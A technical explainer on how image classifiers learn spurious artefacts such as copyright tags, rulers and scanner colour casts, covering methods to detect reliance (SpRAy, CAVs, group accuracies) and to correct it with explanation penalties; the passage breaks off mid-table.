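# Correcting image classifiers with explanations: finding learned artefacts and removing reliance on them

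## Artefacts, shortcuts and how reliance is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "car". Developers train it on labelled examples, and it can learn to produce the right label for a reason unrelated to the object in the picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, that recognised horses about as well as the best systems of its time. Roughly a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom left corner, and the classifier had learned to use the tag. It stopped labelling a horse picture "horse" when the researchers edited the tag out, and it changed its label for a picture of a sports car on a meadow to "horse" when they added the tag.

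Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to the questioner's small involuntary movements.

The link between tag and label is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but not because of the task. The tag is an artefact, meaning a feature of the images that is spuriously correlated with the label. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists as artefacts both objects, such as plasters and rulers beside skin lesions, and slight shifts in colour or brightness caused by different scanners. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artefact instead of, or alongside, the features that define the task. Correction is any retraining or editing meant to stop a trained model from relying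 on an artefact.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces a score for every class. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of images, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers hold back some images from training, using a validation set to choose settings and a test set to measure final performance. They often start with a network already trained on a larger collection and train it further on their own images, which is called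 fine-tuning.

The training loss depends only on whether the model predicts the labels correctly. A tag that co-occurs with the label "horse" lowers the loss just as a mane does, so nothing in training favours the mane. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the source of much of the current vocabulary, points out that a model's decision rule may depend entirely on such a feature.

When two features both predict the label, which one a model relies on depends on their predictivity and availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity, for two classes, as the fraction of examples in which the feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature, and it has no agreed formula. Different researchers have equated it with low spatial frequency, or with how well a linear readout recovers the feature from an untrained network.

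In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which feature networks use when an easy one and a harder one both predict the label. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car and the other paired the digit one with a truck, so either half was enough to get every label right. After training, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles did not change it. The networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, because the digits were easier.

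Networks can rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that is more predictive. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations* (2020), this happened when the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.8 and the harder one 0.9. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) shows theoretically that the bias towards available features is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of standard nonlinear units, but absent in a linear network.

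Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when the easy feature stops winning. They treat training as a search for the shortest total description of the labels. A candidate model costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each training image because its predictions are imperfect, so with N images the part of the total that differs between models is

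L + N × D.

A shortcut has a smaller L than a model that uses the object itself, and usually a larger D. The object-based model has the lower total, L + ND, only when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. More data therefore helps, provided that the data contain exceptions to the shortcut. If the artefact matches the label in every training image, the shortcut has no excess D, and adding more images of the same kind never makes the object-based model preferable. Marty and colleagues also predict a second transition, in which very large datasets favour learning complicated cues to where an image came from. Their networks followed the predicted sequence on coloured digits with added watermarks, though these images are very different from photographs or X-rays.

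### Four kinds of explanation

In this literature, an explanation is an account of what a prediction depended on. Many explanations are attribution maps, which are heat maps showing how much each pixel or internal unit contributed to one prediction.

The simplest map uses the input gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributed to the score. When Lapuschkin and colleagues computed gradients for a network playing the video game Breakout, the strongest values lay around the ball, where a ball would have changed the output most, rather than on the ball itself.

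Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score instead. It starts from the output and works backwards, splitting the relevance of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. Suppose a unit holds relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1: they receive 4 and 2. Nothing is lost on the way, so the relevances R of all the pixels add up to the original score:

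R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) extended the method to Fisher vector classifiers and used it to look for flaws in the same photograph collection. These classifiers are an older design that summarises local image statistics, and the one that had learned the horse tag was of this type.

Pixel heat maps are of little use for a colour cast, which covers the whole image. A concept activation vector (CAV) describes the artefact inside the network. A layer's activations for one image are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier is fitted to separate the points for images with the artefact from those for images without it, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane. The gradient of the class score along that direction measures the model's sensitivity to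 the artefact. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that both sets of images should come from the same class. Otherwise the direction mixes the artefact with real features of the class in which it usually appears.

A counterfactual image is a minimally altered version of an image that changes the model's prediction. Delzer and Bender give an example from a smile classifier trained on pictures whose watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled. One counterfactual changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark more opaque, without changing the mouth. The altered image has to stay realistic, because faint noise can also change a prediction without showing a person which feature mattered.

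Several correction methods also need a mask, which marks the image regions that belong to the object or the artefact. People can draw masks by hand or derive them from attribution maps.

### Groups and accuracy measures

Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the artefact alone is added, removed or altered. Cutting the tag from a horse picture or adding it to a car picture tests this directly. The accuracy measures below show the effects of reliance over many images.

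With two classes and one artefact, every image falls into one of four groups, according to its class and whether the artefact is present. This example uses 1,000 images, in the proportions that Delzer and Bender used for several of their datasets, and a model that relies only on the artefact. The model predicts class B when the artefact is present and class A when it is absent.

| Group | Images | Model's prediction | Accuracy in the group |
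|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, without artefact | 490 | A | 100% |
| Class A, with artefact | 10 | B | 0% |
| Class B, without artefact | 10 | A | 0% |
| Class B, with artefact | 490 | B | 100% |

The model classifies 980 of the 1,000 images correctly, and it also scores 98% on ordinary validation data, which have the same proportions. But its average group accuracy, the mean of the four group accuracies, is 50%, no better than random guessing. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%.

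Real networks come close to this. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets consists of synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the artefact. A network trained on it in the usual way scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its average group accuracy was 49.7% and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. On the training images it scored 100% in every group because it had memorised the few exceptions, so group accuracies reveal a shortcut only when measured on images not used for training. Each group also needs enough images. The validation set had only two in each small group, so the accuracy for those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

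Researchers can use another pair of measures when they can insert the artefact themselves. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the artefact, and artefact accuracy is accuracy on test images with the artefact inserted into every class. Pahde and colleagues use both and treat a large gap between them as a sign of reliance. The gap reveals reliance when a model recognises the object without the artefact but makes errors when the artefact appears. It does not reveal reliance in the model in the table, which labels every clean image A and every altered image B. On a test set with equal numbers of images from the two classes, that model scores 50% on both measures, so the gap is zero even though the model relies entirely on the artefact. The level of clean accuracy therefore matters as well as the gap.

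### Three separate questions

Discussions of artefacts often conflate three questions: whether the artefact is in the data, whether the model relies on it, and whether the explanation shows it.

Counting can show whether an artefact is in the data. Someone can go through the horse pictures and find the tag on a fifth of them without running a model. But the tag's presence does not show whether a model relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on the same test photographs. On horses, their average precision (a score for how well a model ranks the right images first) was almost the same, at 80.45% and 81.60%. Removing the tag left the network's prediction virtually unchanged. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers had fine-tuned the network on the 2012 edition of the collection after earlier training on the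 much larger ImageNet. They think this earlier training, which included zebras and sorrel horses, had already given the network robust features for horses. Still, the test scores alone could not have revealed the difference between the two models.

The direct way to test whether a model relies on an artefact is to change the artefact and watch the output. An explanation is indirect evidence, and it can miss an artefact the model uses. In one case, researchers had padded photographs to make them square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, which the neural network used as a cue. People who inspected the network's heat maps for all 20 classes overlooked this. The researchers found it only when they grouped the maps by similarity. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the output. A handful of heat maps can also look sound because the artefact is missing from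 those images.

Plausibility, whether an explanation matches what people expect, is easy to confuse with fidelity, whether it matches what the model actually uses. In one test, Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to skin images and checked the heat maps against a mask of the whole artefact. The overlap was poor because the models had responded mainly to the circle's border, so the maps may have been faithful to the models even though they looked wrong against the mask. The opposite case, in which the map has moved onto the object as people hoped but the output still changes with the artefact, is more dangerous for correction.

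### When a fall in accuracy is the right result

Suppose a correction works completely on the model in the table, which now judges by the object and is right 90% of the time in every group. Its accuracy on ordinary test data falls from 98% to 90%, while average group accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and worst-group accuracy from 0% to 90%. The model had gained the lost eight points from the artefact, which helped only because the test data came from the same source as the training data and contained the same artefact. Clean accuracy can fall for the same reason if the classes aren't balanced. Of the 500 images without the artefact, 490 belong to class A, so a model can also use the artefact's absence to predict the class.

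The loss still has a price if the model will only ever run where the correlation holds. Anywhere else, the 98% was never available.

Collateral damage is the loss of useful features that occurs when a correction suppresses an artefact. A second correction might also end all reliance on the artefact but leave the model right only 70% of the time in every group. Average group accuracy would still rise from 50% to 70%, so the correction would look successful compared with the uncorrected model. The 20-point loss would show only in comparison with a better reference, such as the first correction or a model trained on images in which artefact and label are unrelated. Pahde and colleagues give a medical example of how such damage could arise. A network's representation of the colour patterns that mark a skin lesion may be entangled with its representation of natural skin tone, in which case suppressing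 one can weaken the other.

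## Finding the artefact with explanations

Altering an artefact and watching the output shows whether a model relies on it, but someone has to suspect the artefact first. Training sets can hold millions of images, too many for anyone to look through. Explanations can narrow the search because they point to the features the model uses. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out that most explanations still depend on the investigator. Measuring a model's sensitivity to a CAV works only for a concept that someone has already named. Reading attribution maps one by one doesn't require naming a concept first, but it is laborious and depends on how observant the reader is.

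### Grouping attribution maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, automates part of the reading of attribution maps. It groups similar maps, on the assumption that a model produces similar maps when it classifies images for the same reason. A person then looks at some images from each group. Developers usually run the analysis on one class at a time, since otherwise the groups may just reproduce the classes.

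The first step is to compute a map for every image in the class, usually by layer-wise relevance propagation. Shrinking the maps can make the later steps faster and more robust. Each map is now a list of numbers, r. The second step builds a graph in which every map is a node and the weight of each edge is the similarity of the two maps it joins. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of maps i and j:

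s_ij = exp(−‖r_i − r_j‖² / 2σ²).

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and σ determines how quickly the value falls towards 0 as the maps diverge. A common variant keeps only the edges between near neighbours and sets the rest to 0.

The third step turns the graph into coordinates. Let S be the table of all similarities and D a diagonal table holding each map's total similarity to the others. The normalised Laplacian of the graph is

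L = I − D⁻¹S,

where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per map, that L only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues have nearly equal entries for maps that are strongly connected. Suppose maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, maps 3 and 4 do too, and all other similarities are 0. Then L has two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, which can be written (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Taking one number from each gives every map a pair of coordinates: (1, 0) for maps 1 and 2, and (0, 1) for maps 3 and 4. The two groups are now two separate points.

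Real groups are never this cleanly separated, but a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest that the network uses several distinct strategies for the class. Jumps of this kind pointed to the aeroplane class, where the network was using the padding around the photographs.

The last steps are to cluster the new coordinates with an ordinary algorithm, or plot them in two dimensions, and inspect the groups. Researchers make these plots with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep neighbouring points close together. In one demonstration, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a training set red and left all other digits white. The maps for the zeros fell into two clear clusters, one for images the model recognised by colour and one for images it recognised by shape.

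On the horse photographs, SpRAy produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two it used the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. This single artefact produced two groups, probably because the tag's position changes with the shape of the photograph.

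### Why internal relevance scores find more

The formula for s_ij compares two maps pixel by pixel, so it can detect an artefact only if the artefact appears in roughly the same place each time. A ruler beside a mole can lie along any edge of the image and at any angle. Two maps that highlight a ruler, one at the top and one on the left, hardly overlap, so the formula scores them as no more alike than maps of unrelated images.

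Layer-wise relevance propagation also gives every unit inside the network a relevance score. In the networks used here, each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to one pattern, wherever it appears in the image. Keeping only the highest score in each channel gives one number per channel and discards the position. If some channels respond to rulers, all the images in which a ruler influenced the prediction will have high scores in those channels.

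Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions on a 50-layer network trained on ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions. They used only the melanoma images and took internal relevance from the third of the network's four blocks of layers. Clustering the pixel maps revealed the dark circular border that some microscopes leave, which always surrounds the lesion. Clustering the internal scores revealed that border and also a group of images with rulers. Those same ruler images were scattered across the whole plot of pixel maps. The internal version can also group images by a colour cast.

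However, someone has to pick the layer. For the brightness of a plain background, Delzer and Bender got clearer groups from a layer in the middle of the network than from one near the output, while their more complex artefacts usually needed the late layers. They found the right layer by trial and error. They could not judge a layer by how good its heat maps looked, because easy-to-read maps of faces often failed to form useful groups, while poor-looking maps of simple squares often succeeded. The maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups.

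### Searching among neurons

The table of relevance scores has one row per image and one column per neuron (here, a channel). Clustering the rows groups images, while clustering the columns groups neurons that the model uses on the same images. Pahde and colleagues computed the cosine distance between every pair of columns, which compares the patterns of scores regardless of their overall size, and plotted the neurons in two dimensions with UMAP. They looked for neurons far from the main group, then examined the images for which each of these neurons mattered most.

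For melanoma, one outlying group of neurons responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. For benign keratosis, a harmless growth, outlying neurons responded to reflections and rulers, and the ruler neurons were the same ones as for melanoma. A related method called DORA, which compares what makes neurons activate rather than how the model uses them, also found rulers, along with white hair.

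This search assumes that the network has many neurons with overlapping roles, so that an unusual one stands out. It also assumes that people can tell what a neuron responds to. When the researchers brightened some chest X-rays of one class, clustering the images easily found the altered ones. Clustering the neurons did not, because the example images for the relevant neurons did not clearly show that brightness was the common factor.

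A neuron may also respond to several unrelated features, or share one feature with other neurons, so the search can instead use directions, each a weighted combination of many neurons. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. These candidates require no labels, but they may not include one that matches the artefact.

### From a few examples to labels and masks

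An outlying cluster may contain only some of the images with the artefact, whereas most correction methods need to know which images have it, and some need to know where. Pahde and colleagues use a first small set to find the rest. They fit a CAV, h, to the images found so far and score every other image x by projecting its activations a(x) onto that direction:

score(x) = h · a(x).

A high score means the artefact is probably present. Someone inspects the highest-scoring images that are still labelled clean, corrects the labels, fits a new CAV to the larger set, and repeats this until the labels stop changing. A variant scores relevance instead of activation, which helps when a feature is an artefact for one class and a valid sign for another.

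To test the ranking, they fitted CAVs with existing artefact labels and measured average precision on unseen images. Plasters beside skin lesions scored 0.98 or more in every tested layer of two convolutional networks, and rulers scored between 0.85 and 0.93. The score for pacemakers in chest X-rays depended heavily on the layer. In one network, it was 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one.

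A CAV usually ranked images better than the best single neuron, which reached only 0.70 for rulers. But in the last block of the 50-layer network, one neuron scored 0.95 for pacemakers and the CAV 0.77. Some of the apparent errors were labelling mistakes, since high-scoring images labelled clean turned out to contain a ruler or a pacemaker. The tests did not vary the number of labelled images at the start, so they do not show how few are enough. A direction that ranks images well can still be a poor estimate of the artefact's true direction, and this error matters more when the aim is to remove the artefact.

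The same score can be used to produce a mask. The score is a sum of terms, one for each channel, and layer-wise relevance propagation can trace these terms back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where the evidence for the artefact lies, and a threshold turns it into a mask. Pahde and colleagues checked the masks for two artefacts that they had inserted themselves, so they knew the correct area. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the computed and correct masks by the total area covered by either.

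The overlap reached 0.68 for a timestamp added to images of the digestive tract, but never exceeded 0.16 for the black circle added to skin images, where the models responded mainly to the border. The best layer for finding the images was not always the best for locating the artefact. A brightness or colour shift cannot have a useful mask.

### How accurate the labels are

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could replace hand-made labels. They used several sets of 1,000 images in which the artefact matched the label in all but 10 images of each class. These exceptions matter most for correction because they are the only images where the artefact and the label differ. The table gives the results for the small groups in four of the datasets.

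| Artefact | Small group (10 images each) | Images SpRAy placed there | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 |
| Background brightness | Bright square, bright background | 11 | 9 |
| Watermark opacity | Not smiling, bold watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Watermark opacity | Smiling, faint watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Hospital colour cast | Healthy tissue, unusual colour for its class | No usable labels | – |
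| Hospital colour cast | Tumour tissue, unusual colour for its class | 11 | 8 |
| Gender, in a hair-colour task | Both | No usable labels | – |

For background brightness, the labels were almost perfect. For watermark opacity, only 6 of the 30 images placed in one small group belonged there, an accuracy of 20%, though those 6 were more than half of the 10 true exceptions. Accuracies in the large groups were above 99%, but this is only slightly better than the 98% obtained by giving every image in a class its usual artefact label.

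In a second version of each dataset, only one class had a strong link to the artefact, and the watermark yielded no usable labels here either. The researchers also used microscope images of ovarian follicles, where follicle size naturally correlates with growth stage. Each class had more than a hundred exceptions to this correlation, yet the labels were right for only 76% and 63% of the images that SpRAy placed in those two groups.

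The failure on watermarks is surprising, because a copyright tag was the best-known success of the original method. Some of the horse photographs had the tag and others did not, whereas every face in Delzer and Bender's set had a watermark that varied only in opacity. Ten exceptions may also be too few, and too different from one another, to form a recognisable cluster. Anders and colleagues add that, more generally, naturally occurring artefacts almost always appear alongside real features of the class, so they influence the prediction less than a trigger planted by an attacker and are harder to detect.

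Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms, which almost never produced usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. So they computed many t-SNE and UMAP plots with different settings and drew the boundaries by hand. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to break the large one into pieces, which could mislead someone who did not know how many groups to expect. Delzer and Bender did know, and they doubt that someone who did not would have arrived at the same labels. Errors in the labels carry over into the corrections that use them.

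Some of the groups the researchers found reflected a different artefact. A few of the tissue images had a black bar across part of them, and by chance all of these were in the healthy class. The bar stood out more than the colour cast and prevented the researchers from finding the cast in that class. In the hair-colour task, the images often grouped by background colour instead of by gender. Such results are useful leads for someone looking for unknown artefacts, though they are failures when the goal is to label a known one.

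### Searching without knowing the artefact

In most tests of detection, the researchers know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied detection by users who do not know in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an artefact to every image of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

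They first checked whether a model relied on the artefact by adding it to images that did not have it and that the model did not assign to the artefact's class. They then counted how many images switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the artefact if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three artefacts.

The researchers then compared explanations from the two kinds of model. They tested four types of attribution map based on gradients, a test of sensitivity to CAVs, and a method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Three comparisons covered different situations:

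- For a known artefact, they checked whether the explanation of an image containing it pointed to the artefact. Attribution maps and CAVs did this for the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.
- For an unknown artefact, they compared the two models' explanations of images without it. If these look the same, a user who sees only such images gets no warning. None of the methods could reliably tell the models apart.
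- For false alarms, they explained images containing the artefact with the normal model. Attribution maps could suggest that this model relied on the artefact when it did not.

The comparison for unknown artefacts is severe. An attribution map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture, so one would expect similar maps. A developer who can examine the training images is in a better position, because some of them contain the tag.

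Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers chose at random which participants to warn about possible artefacts. They compared attribution maps, CAV sensitivity, influential training images and a predictions-only control. No type of explanation helped unwarned participants detect the classifier's reliance on artefacts. Among those who were warned, only CAV sensitivity helped, and only for visible artefacts.

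These results are strong evidence against giving people individual explanations and expecting them to notice an artefact. They are less relevant to SpRAy, because none of the methods in the study groups explanations across a whole dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation and concludes, more positively, that some may be effective when the artefact is unknown.

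The best evidence that SpRAy can find unknown artefacts comes from unplanned discoveries. The aeroplane padding is the clearest case, because a later test confirmed that the network relied on it. The black bar and the background colours were also unexpected, but Delzer and Bender did not test how much their models relied on them. These discoveries show that the method can work, but not how often it misses an artefact.

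### Using the model's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's errors to rank possible artefacts. The method needs a trained model and images with ordinary class labels, but no artefact labels. It does not change the model.

The method begins by building a list of concepts for each class. The researchers cut patches from the images that the model assigns to the class and record the activations for each patch. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each patch's activations as a sum of a few shared patterns, with weights that are never negative. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and a person can see what it represents by looking at the patches where it is strongest.

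The next step examines two types of error. A false negative for "waterbird" is a waterbird that the model labelled as something else, and a false positive is another bird that it labelled "waterbird". Suppose the model relies partly on water in the background. The false negatives will tend to be waterbirds photographed over land, and the false positives will tend to be land birds photographed over water. For each error, the method computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activations a and takes one step of size d towards the right answer:

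a′ = a − d∇L(a).

Only the activations for that image change, while the weights stay the same. The method then checks which concepts are active before and after the step. An artefact should tend to appear when the step corrects a false negative and disappear when it corrects a false positive. For each concept, the score is the average of two differences:

score = ½ [(FN after − FN before) + (FP before − FP after)],

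where FN and FP are the shares of false negatives and false positives in which the concept is active. If a water concept is active in 20% of the false negatives before the step and 90% after it, and in 80% of the false positives before and 30% after, its score is ½ (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.6. Real features of the bird should score lower, on the assumption that they are already present in false negatives and absent from false positives.

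Vitry and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird images in which the background matched the label in 95% of the training set. For concepts with a score above 0.55, background made up, on average, more than 80% of the patches that activated them most. The researchers also measured the correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each concept and the true background label. Among the statistically significant pairs, the average was 0.39 for the concepts that the method had flagged and 0.15 for the others.

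The match was much weaker for hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the known artefact. The flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.16 with gender, against 0.12 for the rest, and none exceeded 0.4. Still, suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 percentage points on this set and 17.9 on Waterbirds, so the flagged concepts affected the predictions. Gender may be too complex for a single concept built from small patches to capture, and SpRAy also failed to find it.

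The researchers chose the threshold of 0.55 after checking scores against known artefacts. On coloured digits, models trained without an artefact had no concept above 0.7, so concepts scoring between 0.55 and 0.7 could be false alarms. The method also needs enough errors to study, and the example model that relied only on the artefact made just 20 in 1,000 images. However, the images can come from a different source than the training data, and the model would make many more errors on a source where the artefact no longer matches the label.

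### What people still have to decide

All of these methods produce candidates, and someone has to judge whether each one is an artefact. Pahde and colleagues note that an outlying group can reflect a valid medical sign that the model seldom needs, so a specialist should look at it before anyone removes it. Anders and colleagues argue that whether a feature is an artefact or useful often depends on what people expect of the model. For example, the hurdles in the horse photographs are good evidence of a horse if the model only has to sort pictures of sporting events, but they are useless for finding horses in a field.

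The opposite mistake is to look only at the unusual groups, because an artefact that dominates a class does not look unusual. Pahde and colleagues showed this by adding a burst of constant signal to half of the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in one class. The altered recordings formed a coherent group, but it was not an outlier, because using the burst had become one of the model's normal strategies. Similarly, images of the digestive tract that showed an insertion tube formed a group that was not an outlier.

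For the heart recordings, a search among neurons did reveal an outlying group that responded to the burst. A method that describes each class by its typical strategies rather than its exceptions also revealed the artefact. One of these strategies relied on the burst and covered 50% of the test recordings, the same proportion the researchers had altered. If an artefact appeared in every example of a class, the class would contain no contrasting group, and a person would have to notice the artefact in the model's ordinary behaviour.

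## Retraining with a penalty on the explanation

A model can keep relying on a known artefact because ordinary training rewards only correct labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) changed the loss so that it rises when the model's explanation gives weight to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. Later methods take the same approach but penalise a different kind of explanation or obtain the marks differently.

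### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as the explanation. For one image, their loss is

L = −Σ_k y_k log p_k + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + μ Σ_i θ_i².

The term with y_k is the ordinary classification loss, where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the term with λ, A is the mask, with A_d = 1 if pixel d should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly pixel d affects the log probabilities of the classes, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that influence. The sum over the model's weights θ_i is weight decay, a standard term that keeps the weights small.

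Training needs one extra step per batch. After computing the class probabilities, the program differentiates the summed log probabilities with respect to the pixels, keeps only the values inside the mask, and sums their squares. It adds this penalty to the classification loss, differentiates the total with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights. Because the penalty already contains a derivative, the program has to differentiate a derivative, which takes extra time and memory.

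Gradients of log probabilities worked best in practice. When a model is very confident, changing a pixel barely changes its probabilities, so their gradients can be close to zero even for a pixel the model relies on. The same change still shifts the logarithms of the small probabilities.

The researchers decided against rewarding large gradients on the object because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and in a good model they are often small. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because human masks may be imprecise. With a penalty, the model can still use a marked pixel if doing so lowers the classification loss enough.

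The penalty weight λ is hard to choose. Developers usually pick the setting with the best validation accuracy, but if the validation images contain the same artefact, this favours models that rely on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. In their tests, an imbalance of a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced accuracy to chance.

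A mask can supply information that the labels lack. In one experiment, tiny coloured images belonged to a class if their four corners matched and three pixels along the top all differed. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels fit either rule equally well, and adding more such images could not have changed that. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but they learned the other one when the researchers used masks to penalise reliance on the corners. This required masks on about 1,000 images, 5% of the set, or on only 50 if every training batch included masked images.

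In the best-known early experiment, Ross and colleagues added a decoy to images of handwritten digits, a 4 by 4 pixel grey square in a random corner. The square's brightness depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A small network scored 96% on the ordinary digits. When trained on the decoy version without a penalty, it got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When a mask marked the squares and the explanation was penalised there, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. Because the brightness was random in the test set, test accuracy shows whether the network relied on the squares. The test was an easy one, though, because the mask was exact and the squares never overlapped the digit.

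The same researchers also tried a method that needs no masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained another network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. They repeated this to produce several models for an expert to choose from. On the decoy digits, one round was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy. By the last round, some models had started to use the squares again.

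### What a small penalty guarantees

In a linear model, the penalty does exactly what its designers intended. Let the output be

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ measures the object and x₂ the artefact. The gradient is (w₁, w₂), the mask keeps only the second entry, and the penalty on the output gradient is λw₂². Raising x₂ by 1 changes the output by w₂, so the penalty is λ times the square of the model's reliance. Weight decay would shrink w₁ as well.

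Suppose the artefact equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the object feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1. Without the penalty, a model that minimises the average squared error uses only the artefact, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. With λ = 1, both weights are 1/3. With λ = 10, w₁ is about 0.48 and w₂ about 0.05. As λ grows, w₂ approaches zero without reaching it, and the model relies more on the object feature even though it is noisier.

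This guarantee disappears when the output is a curve. Consider a model whose output depends on the artefact x as

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

Its gradient is 6x(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. If the artefact is absent from some training images (x = 0) and fully present in the others (x = 1), the penalty is zero on every image, even though adding the artefact raises the output from 0 to 1. The gradient reaches 1.5 at x = 0.5, but the penalty is never computed there because no training image has that value.

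A model that detects a watermark could plausibly respond to its presence but not to slight changes in its brightness. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. A low penalty therefore shows that small changes to the artefact in the training images have little effect, but the model can still rely on the artefact, meaning that its output changes when the whole artefact is added or removed.

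### Penalising a contribution

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with a contextual decomposition score. This method takes a group of pixels S and splits the class scores g(x), the values from which the network computes its probabilities, into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x).

Here β is the contribution of the group and γ is everything else. The calculation carries both parts through the network layer by layer. The new loss is

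L = −Σ_k y_k log p_k + λ Σ_S |β(x_S) − t_S|,

where t_S is the contribution that the developer wants, usually zero for an artefact. In the linear model, the artefact's contribution is w₂x₂, so the penalty again targets w₂. On the curve, a score that splits up the whole output would not vanish at x = 1, because x is the only input and the output of 1 has to come from it. In a network with many interacting inputs, though, the division between β and γ depends on the method's rules, and a small β is not a direct measurement of what would happen without the artefact.

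Since β comes from a forward pass, training doesn't require a derivative of a derivative. Developers can also freeze the early layers and fine-tune the rest with little computation. Without freezing, training on the decoy digits was slower than with the gradient penalty. One pass through the training data took 17.1 seconds, compared with 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with no penalty. Accuracy on those digits rose from 60.1% to 97.2%, slightly below the 99.0% reached with the gradient penalty.

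The main experiment used skin images from the ISIC collection, 19,372 of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. Coloured patches appeared in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Rieger and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and penalised any contribution of the patches to its predictions. The table gives averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of malignant lesions found with the share of malignant predictions that are correct.

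| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, test images without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
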